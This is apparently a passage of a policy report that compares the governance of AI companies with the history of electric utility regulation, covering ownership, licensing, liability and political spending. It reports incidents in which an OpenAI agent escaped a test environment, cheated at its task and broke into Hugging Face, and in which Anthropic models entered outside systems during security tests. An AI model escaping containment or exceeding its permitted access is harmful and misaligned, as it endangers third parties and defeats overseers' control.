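Local opposition can stop or delay data centers, so a town can bargain over taxes, jobs and land, much as cities once bargained with electric utilities over franchises. A 2026 article in Resources, the magazine of the research group Resources for the Future, cites an estimate that such opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of data center investment in the United States. But a town has no special claim to control what the models do, and most of the people the models affect live elsewhere.

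The same article compares AI with climate change instead of early utilities, because both pose global and possibly irreversible risks. This comparison better reflects how widely AI's harms could spread, but it is little help on questions of ownership. The greatest risks from climate change are also decades or more away, whereas some AI experts expect catastrophic risks within a few years.

Some objections concern the conclusions people draw from the comparison with utilities. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complains that every major technology brings calls for central control or government ownership. Even Latitude Media's *The case for AI as a public utility*, a sponsored opinion piece by an investor at a utility company's venture arm, concedes that heavy regulation might stifle such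 a fast-changing field. These are reasons to be cautious about government control and heavy regulation, but they do not show that the present owners will keep people safe.

### Measuring what a model does

A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever generates it, so customers could compare a public plant's price of 3 cents with a private company's 6. Token prices are harder to compare because models can use different numbers of tokens for the same task. A model priced at $1 per million tokens that needs 3 million costs $3 for the task, while one priced at $2 per million that needs only 1 million costs $2. A public AI company would be a poor yardstick for private ones unless someone could also compare the quality of their work.

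Safety is harder to measure than quality. An inspector could test a wire's insulation, and casualty insurers knew which missing safeguards to charge extra for. But an AI model can behave well in thousands of tests and badly in the next, as Anthropic found in 2026 when it searched for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The tests were meant to be simulations, but a setup error had connected some to the internet.

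Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had entered an outside organization's systems. If every run carried that risk, a review of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one. In September, Anthropic (2026) added another incident that the first search had missed because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access.

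Owners can't easily dismiss managers for poor safety if they can't tell how safe the models are. Cooperative members in South Carolina could fire their board once a newspaper had printed the directors' pay. The owners of an AI company couldn't learn as much about its models from any single figure.

### Customers and people at risk

Most early electrical accidents harmed people near the wires, who often lived in the city the company served. The organizations affected in the Anthropic tests did not have to be customers or shareholders to be at risk. A model entered one company's systems because a fictional company in the exercise shared its name. Another company was affected when its computers automatically installed software that a model had put online. That software ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

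Anthropic began its review after an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the security researcher Alan Woodward says the agent cheated at a task it was given rather than running amok. None of OpenAI's owners stood to gain from the break-in. Better owners might have paid for better containment, but good intentions alone would not have prevented the break-in.

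Who the owners are still affects how much they will pay for safety. Owners who count only their own losses will pay for a precaution when:

**s × H > C**

Here C is the cost of the precaution, H is the harm it should prevent, and s is the share of that harm the owners would bear. In the wildfire example, $20,000 of tree-trimming and repairs prevented an expected harm of $50,000, so the owners gain if they would bear more than 40% of the damage. Voters who own a city utility could easily bear that much, because the fire would burn their own houses.

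Suppose all 900 million of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 11% of the world's population, owned OpenAI as a cooperative. If an accident harmed people at random, the same precaution would save the members only $5,500, and they would vote it down. They would approve only precautions that prevented at least $9 of harm for every dollar spent.

The example is crude, since many people would pay something to protect strangers, and AI users may have more to lose than the average person. But customers also want cheap and unrestricted service, which weakens their interest in safety. A cooperative could therefore keep prices low and still be careless about outsiders. A national government would represent everyone in its own country, customers or not, but hardly anyone abroad. Anthropic's trustees have a duty that covers all of humanity, but the people at risk do not choose them.

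Liability can protect people whom the owners do not represent. An AI company that had to pay for all the harm it caused, and could afford to, would buy the precaution whoever owned it. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that the company endangered the public as well as its users and calls it a "public nuisance" (Rebecca Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). New York's judges used the same term for badly insulated wires in 1889. A city official could cut down a wire on the spot, but Bonta has to persuade a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits.

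Bonta also has to find out what happened. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to provide detailed information about the incidents. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Bonta can demand answers on behalf of Californians who have never used ChatGPT, and they would not gain that power if OpenAI's customers owned the company.

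## Regulating private AI companies as utilities

Regulation can protect a company's customers without changing who owns it. State commissions regulated private electric companies this way for decades, and several proposals would do something similar for AI. Sitaraman stresses that American utility regulators used different tools for different industries. They could also use different tools for different parts of the AI business.

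The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023), the research center that Sitaraman directs, divides AI into four layers. Chips do the calculations, cloud companies rent out computers, developers train models on those computers, and applications such as ChatGPT deliver the models to users.

| Tool | What the company would have to do | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| License | Get permission to operate and meet its conditions | Developers of frontier models |
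| Duty to serve | Accept any customer who pays and follows the rules | Cloud computing |
| Equal treatment | Offer rivals the same terms as its own businesses | Chips, cloud computing, and models that other businesses build on |
| Price rules | Charge no more than a regulator allows | Cloud computing, if anywhere |
| Separation | Stay out of certain other businesses | Between cloud computing and models |

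Applications appear nowhere in the last column because a new company can build one on a rented model, so competition is easier there.

### Cloud companies, developers and their customers

Utility rules fit cloud computing best. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (2025), Asad Ramzanali points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of the market and are expanding into AI models. He says they favor some developers when allocating computing power, and that they sign exclusive deals that shut out others. Switching providers can also be difficult and expensive, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025).

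A duty to serve would stop Amazon, which owns 14.6% of Anthropic, from refusing to rent computers to a new developer. An equal-treatment rule would stop Amazon from making that developer wait behind Anthropic. The equal-treatment rule could also cover Nvidia, which has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and could favor them when chips are scarce. American regulators would have less control over the foreign companies that Nvidia relies on, such as the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC.

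A duty to serve would be dangerous if applied to AI models, because developers must be able to refuse someone who wants help breaking into a computer network. A regulator could instead require developers to publish their reasons for refusing customers and apply them equally to everyone.

Equal treatment is more promising for models, but it is hard to enforce. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a 2026 paper by Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan, who want a rule like net neutrality for the developers that startups depend on. Suppose a startup sells a coding tool for $20 a month and pays $12 of that for the model. The model's developer sells a rival tool, also for $20. If the developer starts charging the startup $21 for the model, the startup loses a dollar on every customer. A neutrality rule could make the developer charge its own tool $21 too, but that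 money would stay within the company, and the startup would still go out of business. Separation would solve this, because a developer that sold no coding tool would have no reason to price the startup out of the market.

### Jayapal's charters

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, proposed the broadest licensing plan in October 2026. Her National AI Charter Act is a framework that she has not yet introduced as a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), companies valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. Charters would last ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

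The plan would also put a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate on each company's board. Executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying.

Ten-year charters would have the weakness that Wilcox saw in city franchises, since Congress would probably not close a company with 900 million weekly users when its charter expired. The testing and shutdown powers are more credible because officials could use them on one model at a time. It also seems unwise for Congress to vote on individual companies, given that promoters in Chicago bribed the city council to get franchises. The new authority could handle the large companies too.

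### Why a regulated return would reward more computing

State commissions let a utility recover its costs and earn a return on its plant. The same formula would reward an AI developer for buying more computers.

For example, a developer owns $10 billion of computers, which it writes off over five years, and spends $1 billion a year on everything else. The regulator allows a 12% return, although investors would accept 10%. Leaving out taxes, the company may collect $1 billion + $2 billion + $1.2 billion, or $4.2 billion. Its researchers could find a method that needs half the computers, or its managers could buy twice as many:

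| Choice | Rate base | Allowed revenue | Profit beyond what investors require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same computers | $10 billion | $4.2 billion | $200 million |
| Need half as many | $5 billion | $2.6 billion | $100 million |
| Buy twice as many | $20 billion | $7.4 billion | $400 million |

Shareholders do best if the company doubles its computing, whether or not customers benefit. Regulated utilities also have an incentive to overbuild, but an unneeded power plant mostly wastes money. Extra computers can train a more capable and possibly more dangerous model, so the regulator would be paying companies to race to build one.

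The company could collect the $7.4 billion only if its customers couldn't switch to rivals offering similar models at lower prices, so the regulator would have to keep those rivals out, as Insull wanted the states to do for electricity. Regulated prices would also go out of date quickly. If a service's costs halve every eight months, a price that matches them today will be about 2.8 times the cost in a year.

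For cloud computing, a regulator could cap the price of an hour on a particular chip. Because the cap would not depend on how much the company had invested, it would avoid the bias toward investing more.

### Matching votes to money

The 1935 Act dealt with control more than with prices. Section 11 required the SEC to act when a holding company divided votes unfairly among its investors. The simplest version for AI would be one vote for every share:

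| Holder | Power now | Votes under one share, one vote |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | 50.1% of the general vote | About 9% |
| Anthropic's trust | Elects four of seven directors | None |
| Amazon and Google, at Anthropic | Almost no votes | 28% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Almost complete control of the board | About 26% |
| Microsoft, at OpenAI | Little say over the board | About 27% |
| Mark Zuckerberg, at Meta | About 61% of the votes | About 13% |

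The OpenAI figures date from its 2025 restructuring. The rule would end control by the founders, but also by both bodies that are supposed to put safety ahead of profit. Two companies that sell computing to Anthropic would hold its largest blocks of votes, and each would count as a holding company under the 1935 Act's 10% threshold.

Ordinary shareholders could then remove a reckless founder. But they would bear only a small part of any harm to outsiders, so they would have little reason to spend more on safety than the founder did. If the trusts work, the people at risk are better off with them.

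Congress worried in 1935 that people who controlled a company after investing little in it would use their power to overcharge it. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake and no known supplier to enrich, so that worry applies much less to them than to founders. A law could therefore limit founders' special votes but allow a trust to control a company without owning shares. In return, the trust would have to publish its full agreement and fill empty board seats by a deadline. The deadline would matter because Anthropic's trustees left a board seat empty for about five months in 2026. An outside official could remove trustees who neglected their duties, much as state attorneys general oversee the OpenAI Foundation.

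A regulator would have to decide which trusts qualified, and companies would press it to approve weak ones. Joseph Kennedy warned Roosevelt about that kind of pressure when Congress gave the SEC power over utilities.

### Deals with suppliers

The 1935 Act made a holding company's service subsidiaries charge its utilities at cost. An arm's-length rule, which requires the price an unrelated customer would pay, would suit Amazon and Nvidia better because they sell to many unrelated customers and have to make a profit. It would be most useful where one person controls both sides of a deal, as Musk did when SpaceX bought xAI.

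The law would also need a different definition of a connected company, because a threshold based on votes would miss Google and Amazon. A regulator would have to review the conditions of a deal as well as its price, since even a fairly priced deal can include revenue targets like Google's.

Jayapal would ban cross-equity stakes altogether. Suppliers helped young AI companies get started, as General Electric did for young electric companies, but a company with access to the stock market needs that help less. Suppliers provided $26.0 billion of the $119.5 billion that Anthropic and its selling shareholders raised in November 2026, or about 22%, and other investors might well have bought that stock. A ban that applied only after a company went public would therefore do less harm than one that also covered startups.

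### Limits on other businesses

Under Jayapal's framework, AI companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. They also could not operate in search or social media, or own businesses in fields such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. Presumably, Meta would have to choose between AI and Facebook, and Alphabet would have to separate its models from both its search engine and its cloud business. The framework does not define "AI company," so its effect on any particular company is uncertain.

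Pérez-González's findings offer limited support for such a breakup. Utilities became more efficient after they left their holding companies, but his method relied on utilities hundreds of miles from their parent companies, and that distance has no clear counterpart inside Google.

Breaking up a large group could also weaken liability. If one of Google's models caused a disaster, the profits from search would help pay the victims. A separate AI company with fewer assets might go bankrupt before paying them in full, so it would have less reason to prevent the disaster. Congress could address this by requiring separated companies to carry insurance.

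The other problem is time. The utilities needed about seventeen years to comply with the 1935 Act, and some AI experts expect catastrophic risks much sooner than that. Congress could get faster results by first requiring approval for new acquisitions and dealing with existing businesses later.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

The 1935 Act also barred holding companies from giving money to parties and candidates. The AI industry's political spending in 2026 makes a similar rule appealing. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026) finds a smaller total in federal filings, with $36.0 million spent by groups that want lighter regulation and $26.8 million by groups that want stronger rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's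 Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors. This last figure counts donations, while the other two count spending on races.

Two super PAC networks spent most of the money on the races. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it went to elections, and that Dario Amodei himself gave $1 million.

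Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. PaidForPolitics counts $15.0 million spent for him and $8.2 million against him, together more than a third of all the spending it found. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

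By October, Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but winning elections is only part of what donors want. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency industry gives to candidates who are sure to win, to reward their loyalty and make its own record look better. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. That money cannot have changed many results, but the winners may remember it when they write AI laws. Van Orden's utilities also gave more to winning candidates.

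Companies also lobby between elections. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most either had spent in a quarter, as Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports.

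A ban like the one in the 1935 Act would stop little of this. Federal law already prohibits corporations from giving company money to candidates for Congress. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court held that corporations may spend unlimited amounts on elections independently of candidates, and super PACs use that freedom. Many of the largest AI donors are individuals, whom a ban on company money would not affect. The political action committees of AI and tech companies gave campaigns only $2.4 million, less than 4% of the total in PaidForPolitics' count.

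A ban could have some effect in state elections, though, where state law still lets companies give directly to candidates, and California, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws before Congress has. The other option is disclosure. The Court upheld disclosure rules in *Citizens United*, so Congress could probably revive the 1935 Act's monthly reports on lobbyists' pay and expenses. The Campaign Legal Center also wants stricter enforcement of the rule that super PACs stay independent, though it thinks only a change in the Court's doctrine would solve the problem.

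### What existing rules leave out

None of the main rules for frontier AI companies resembles Section 11:

| Rule | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
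| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 29, 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight |

These duties give outsiders more information about how a company handles risk, but they do not limit who may own it, how it divides votes, which suppliers may buy its shares or what other businesses it may run. New York's registration requirement resembles the 1935 Act's in name, but the Act also required registered holding companies to get approval to issue securities and buy utilities.

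The penalties are also small. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Illinois goes further than the other states because its auditors will not have to rely on what a company chooses to publish. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the state's audit requirement as the first of its kind in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

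Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Board oversight is also weaker when one person elects the board, as at Meta.

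Congress may replace some of the state rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits and protect whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also stop states for three years from regulating how models are developed, and override California's law, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports. States could still regulate how people use AI.

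Insull wanted state commissions partly to escape city councils, much as Leading the Future wants a national law partly to escape the states. A national law could still be good, since a company cannot easily train a different model for each state. But a weak federal law that overrides state laws would remove the threat of something stricter, and a similar threat seems to have helped keep private utilities' prices down.

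### Which companies the rules should cover

Many proposed AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 calculations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this threshold was already failing. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Such models perform better when given more computing time to answer a question, and a training threshold does not count that computing.

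Even the total computing used to train a model is hard to define. A company might generate training data with another model, or restart a failed run from the middle, and regulators would have to decide whether to count that computing. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers smaller companies that are far from the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead, using a trigger such as its yearly spending on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier systems. Company-level rules could cover risks not tied to any one model, such as theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee. Existing law already partly takes this approach. New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the Obernolte and Trahan draft uses the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption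 Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The history of holding companies suggests that a spending threshold for regulation should count all spending under common control. Otherwise, if the threshold were $1 billion, a developer could avoid regulation by spending $600 million through each of two subsidiaries.

A regulator that oversaw only five to ten companies would be easy to capture, because each company would have a great deal at stake and would deal with the same officials constantly. But those companies could not use the rules to burden smaller rivals, as established companies often do, because the rivals would be exempt.

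### Private certifiers and industry standards

Dean Ball has also proposed an alternative to a central regulator, which he thinks would adapt too slowly. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he suggests that the government authorize several private bodies to certify developers that meet a higher standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

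Certifiers could compete for developers by lowering their standards, creating a race to the bottom. Suppose a filter that costs $20 million a year would prevent $50 million of harm from misuse. A developer that had to pay for the harm would buy the filter, but a certified developer, protected from liability, would buy it only if its certifier insisted, and it could move to a certifier that didn't. Under Ball's plan, the government would oversee the certifiers, and there would be safeguards against such a race. The protection is also limited to customers' misuse, so it probably would not cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's own agent did the damage.

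Ball's certifiers would be more trustworthy if, like the fire insurers behind the electrical code, they had to pay for part of the damage when a certified developer's customers caused harm.

Christopher Covino, in a 2024 article for CEPA, a research group on relations between Europe and the United States, prefers the system that keeps the electric grid reliable as a model for governing AI. After the 2003 blackout, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which let an industry association, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, write and enforce standards for grid operators. FERC approves the standards and can ask for new ones. The same law repealed the 1935 Act. Covino thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, could grow into a similar body, and that companies might accept it as the less bad option.

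He concedes that critics will worry about lax standards and regulatory capture. In response, he proposes writing strong government oversight into the law, assigning it to an agency with technical expertise, and letting outside groups take part. That would help, but grid operators also have a reason to police one another that AI companies mostly lack. Grids are connected, so one operator's failure can black out its neighbors. An accident at OpenAI would embarrass Anthropic but would not shut down Claude.

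The grid association was decades old by 2003, but its standards were voluntary until Congress made them mandatory. The White House accord leaves AI companies in much the same position, because they have promised to follow standards but no regulator can punish them if they don't.

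## Public and cooperative ownership of AI

Regulation would leave the AI companies with their present owners. Several proposals would replace those owners or add new ones, and people tend to call all of them public ownership. They differ in who would vote, who would get the money and who could keep a dangerous model from coming out:

| Proposal | Who would vote | Who would get the money | Who could stop a release |
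|---|---|---|---|
| Small government stake, such as OpenAI's 5% | Mostly the present controllers | The public, through a fund, and the other shareholders | The present controllers, or the government as regulator |
| Half ownership, as Senator Bernie Sanders proposes | A federal commission and the other shareholders | The public and the other shareholders, half each | The commission, if it could win over the board |
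| Nationalization | Government officials | The Treasury | The government alone |
| Public developer beside private ones | Officials or public universities | Nobody, though users get a cheap service | Its managers, for its own models only |
| Cooperative | Members, one vote each | Members | The members' board, for its own models only |

### A small government stake

On June 5, 2026, President Trump told reporters that his team would look into having AI companies give the public an ownership stake. He said the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" (Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI had made a similar proposal in an April policy paper, which called for a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the broader economy and give every citizen a share, according to The Decoder.

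A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its stock. Sam Altman wanted every leading American developer to do the same and to put the shares into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* (Tom's Hardware) values the stake at $42.6 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that amount each year, every American would get about $6.

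A 5% stake in OpenAI would not let the government stop a release, because the OpenAI Foundation would still choose the board. The government already had some power over releases as a regulator, and reports of the proposed stake came days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in whether it holds a model back.

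That interest would be smaller than it sounds, because the federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. If a delay cost a profitable company $1 billion, the Treasury would lose $210 million. A 5% stake would add about $40 million to the loss, and a 50% stake about $395 million. But OpenAI loses money, so for now the government collects little income tax from it, whereas a delay would affect the value of its stock immediately. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government's 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion in value.

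In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel. Intel's shares then rose nearly 400%, and Trump said he "should be a stockbroker," according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel stock in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the assets in a trust. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the free-market Abundance Institute, told The Financial Express that deals like Intel's make the government care more about its investment than about the public interest.

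The companies could also influence the government without giving it any stock. In May, Trump canceled the signing of an order on reviewing new models a few hours before the ceremony. According to R&D World, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had called him to argue that the order's 90-day review window would slow American companies in their competition with China. A government stake would give the White House one more reason to take such calls.

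Public owners would also need to see what they own. Fortune found that the government's stakes in private companies do not appear in any SEC filing. Federal budget rules treat a stock purchase as spending and provide little means of recording the returns. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of such deals overlook their civic benefits, but citizens can hardly judge the government as a shareholder if they cannot find out what it holds.

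If the purpose is only to share the money, a tax would do it without giving officials any say in the companies. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, and another academic proposed letting companies pay a tax in stock, in amounts too small to give the government control.

### Sanders's 50%

Sanders introduced a much larger plan on June 18, a bill that would make each big AI company give half its stock to a federal fund, once and without payment. According to a summary of the bill, titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, this would apply to any company with $200 million a year in sales of AI services, computing or advanced robotics. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion. A 5% payout would come to $350 billion a year, or just over $1,000 per American. At the same payout rate, a fund holding 5% of the companies' stock would pay each American about $100.

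A seven-member commission would vote the stock. The president would nominate members from a list supplied by Congress, with no more than four from one party, and seats would go to representatives of labor, AI safety, privacy and public safety. The commission would also name directors to each company's board, according to the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank.

The commission's control would vary by company. According to the summary, companies would hand over stock "in exact proportion of the outstanding equity interests," which seems to mean half of each class. At Meta, the fund would then get half the votes, and Zuckerberg's share would fall from about 61% to about 30%. The commission could block anything that needed a majority, and it would need few other votes to elect a new board.

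Anthropic would be harder for the fund to control, because its founders and its trust each hold their power through a single share. If the fund received only half of the ordinary Class A stock, it would have about 25% of the general vote. The founders would still have 50.1%, and the trust would still elect four directors. Sanders wants to take control from a few billionaires, and his plan would work best against founders who hold ordinary supervoting stock. To take control from the others, Congress would have to rewrite the companies' charters as well as take their shares.

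The commission would have its own conflict of interest, because it would be responsible for public safety and financial solvency while overseeing a fund that paid out cash. If halting risky models cut the companies' value by a tenth, the payout would fall by $35 billion a year, or about $100 a person. Preventing an accident might be worth the loss, but voters would notice the smaller check sooner than the added safety.

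Sanders says the public could not lose money in a crash, which is true of the original investment because taxpayers would pay nothing for the stock. But families might by then rely on the payments, and Congress would be under pressure to rescue companies half owned by the public. The bill would bar the fund from paying for a bailout, though Congress could use other money.

The bill also gives companies with other businesses 90 days to separate their AI operations, whereas the utility groups took about seventeen years. In *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the stock transfer as unconstitutional. The rulings that upheld the 1935 Act would be of limited help to Sanders, because the Act made holding companies give up control of their utilities but let their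 investors keep the value.

Neither idea has advanced much since July. The Congressional Research Service reported in late August that the White House had published no details as of July. A deal would probably need an act of Congress, and Anthropic was not in talks about one in June, according to Quartz (2026). The White House's September accord does not address ownership. Sanders's bill will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, so he would have to reintroduce it.

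### Nationalization

Under nationalization, the government would own the developers outright and decide what they built. The best argument for it is safety, since a national government represents nearly everyone in the country whom an accident could hurt. A single government owner could also stop American companies from racing one another, and it would have no investors to please.

The United States once did something close to this with nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of the country's nuclear material and the plants that produced it, under a civilian commission. Congress let private companies own reactors from 1954, and the commission then had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Critics complained that it went easy on the industry, and in 1974 Congress split the commission in two. That experience suggests that a government AI developer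 would need a separate regulator, although both might still answer to the same president.

Nationalization would be expensive. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion after its listing, and OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March. Buying both at those prices would cost about a third of what the federal government spends in a year. Much of that money would pay investors for profits the companies had not yet earned. Employees could also leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

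The greater danger is that nobody outside the government could check how it used the models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of how an administration might behave. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

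Anthropic could challenge the government's designations in court, and the courts reached different conclusions. In August, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld a second designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

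In that argument, the problem is a developer's power to refuse. But the same power lets Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Foundation stop a harmful use, and a government that shared the Pentagon's view would probably abolish that power if it took over the company. As a customer, the government could punish Anthropic but could not make it change the model, and the company kept its other customers and its right to sue. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have replaced the managers, and the public might never have heard about the disagreement.

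The Pentagon reasonably replies that elected officials should decide how the military fights. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and a company that dictated military policy would be hard to hold accountable too. But this argument supports having Congress write rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and it does not require the government to own the only companies in a position to object. The dispute also involves one administration and one company, so it is better evidence of what a government might do with its power than of what governments usually do.

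A golden share, a more limited option, is a special share that carries a veto over certain decisions and need not pay anything. The federal government got one in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. A golden share in an AI company could give the government only the power to halt a release, with no claim on profits. OpenAI's offer, by contrast, would give the government money but no control.

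Much would depend on how narrowly Congress defined the veto. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had used its U.S. Steel share to stop the company from idling a plant in Illinois. That protected local jobs, which may have been a good cause, but it had little to do with the national security concerns that justified the share. An administration with a broad veto over AI could use it to win concessions on anything it wanted.

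### A public developer beside the private ones

A government could also build its own AI and leave the private companies alone, as cities did with power plants. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, 2024) argues that the government should develop its own systems, partly to avoid depending on a few contractors. The Pentagon dispute strengthens the case, because a government that will not accept a supplier's conditions could use its own model instead of punishing the supplier.

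Switzerland has come closest to having a public AI developer. In September 2025 two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a family of language models. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download the models, the code and the recipe for the training data.

Most other public projects supply computing or money to people who build models elsewhere:

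| Project | What the money is for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | Training the larger model | About 6 million chip-hours, or $15 million at $2.50 an hour |
| CalCompute, California | A public computing cluster | The 2025 law included no money |
| National AI Research Resource, US | Computing and data for researchers | $2.6 billion over six years, as a federal task force proposed in 2023 |
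| Sovereign AI fund, United Kingdom | Investments in AI startups | £500 million, or about $675 million |
| Anthropic, for comparison | Computing in the first half of 2026 | About $9 billion |

The figure for Apertus excludes salaries and failed runs, and assumes a market price for a supercomputer that the Swiss public already owned. California's SB 53 provided for a CalCompute plan, contingent on a later appropriation. The American research resource began as a pilot in 2024 with industry contributions, including $30 million worth from Nvidia and $20 million worth from Microsoft. A public service that relies on donated chips is in a poor position to challenge the companies that donate them.

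Even the full American proposal would be small, averaging about $430 million a year. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and similar companies spent roughly $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, or about $430 million every nine hours.

Apertus used about 7 × 10^24 calculations in training, roughly a fifteenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. It performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 models, which came out in 2024, so it was already well behind the leading private models when it was released. It may still serve as a yardstick, depending on what officials want to measure.

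Apertus is a weak yardstick for price because a programmer who switches to it from Claude gets worse answers. A cheaper, weaker model may be good enough for routine work such as sorting email, but private developers already offer free models, so one more adds little pressure on prices.

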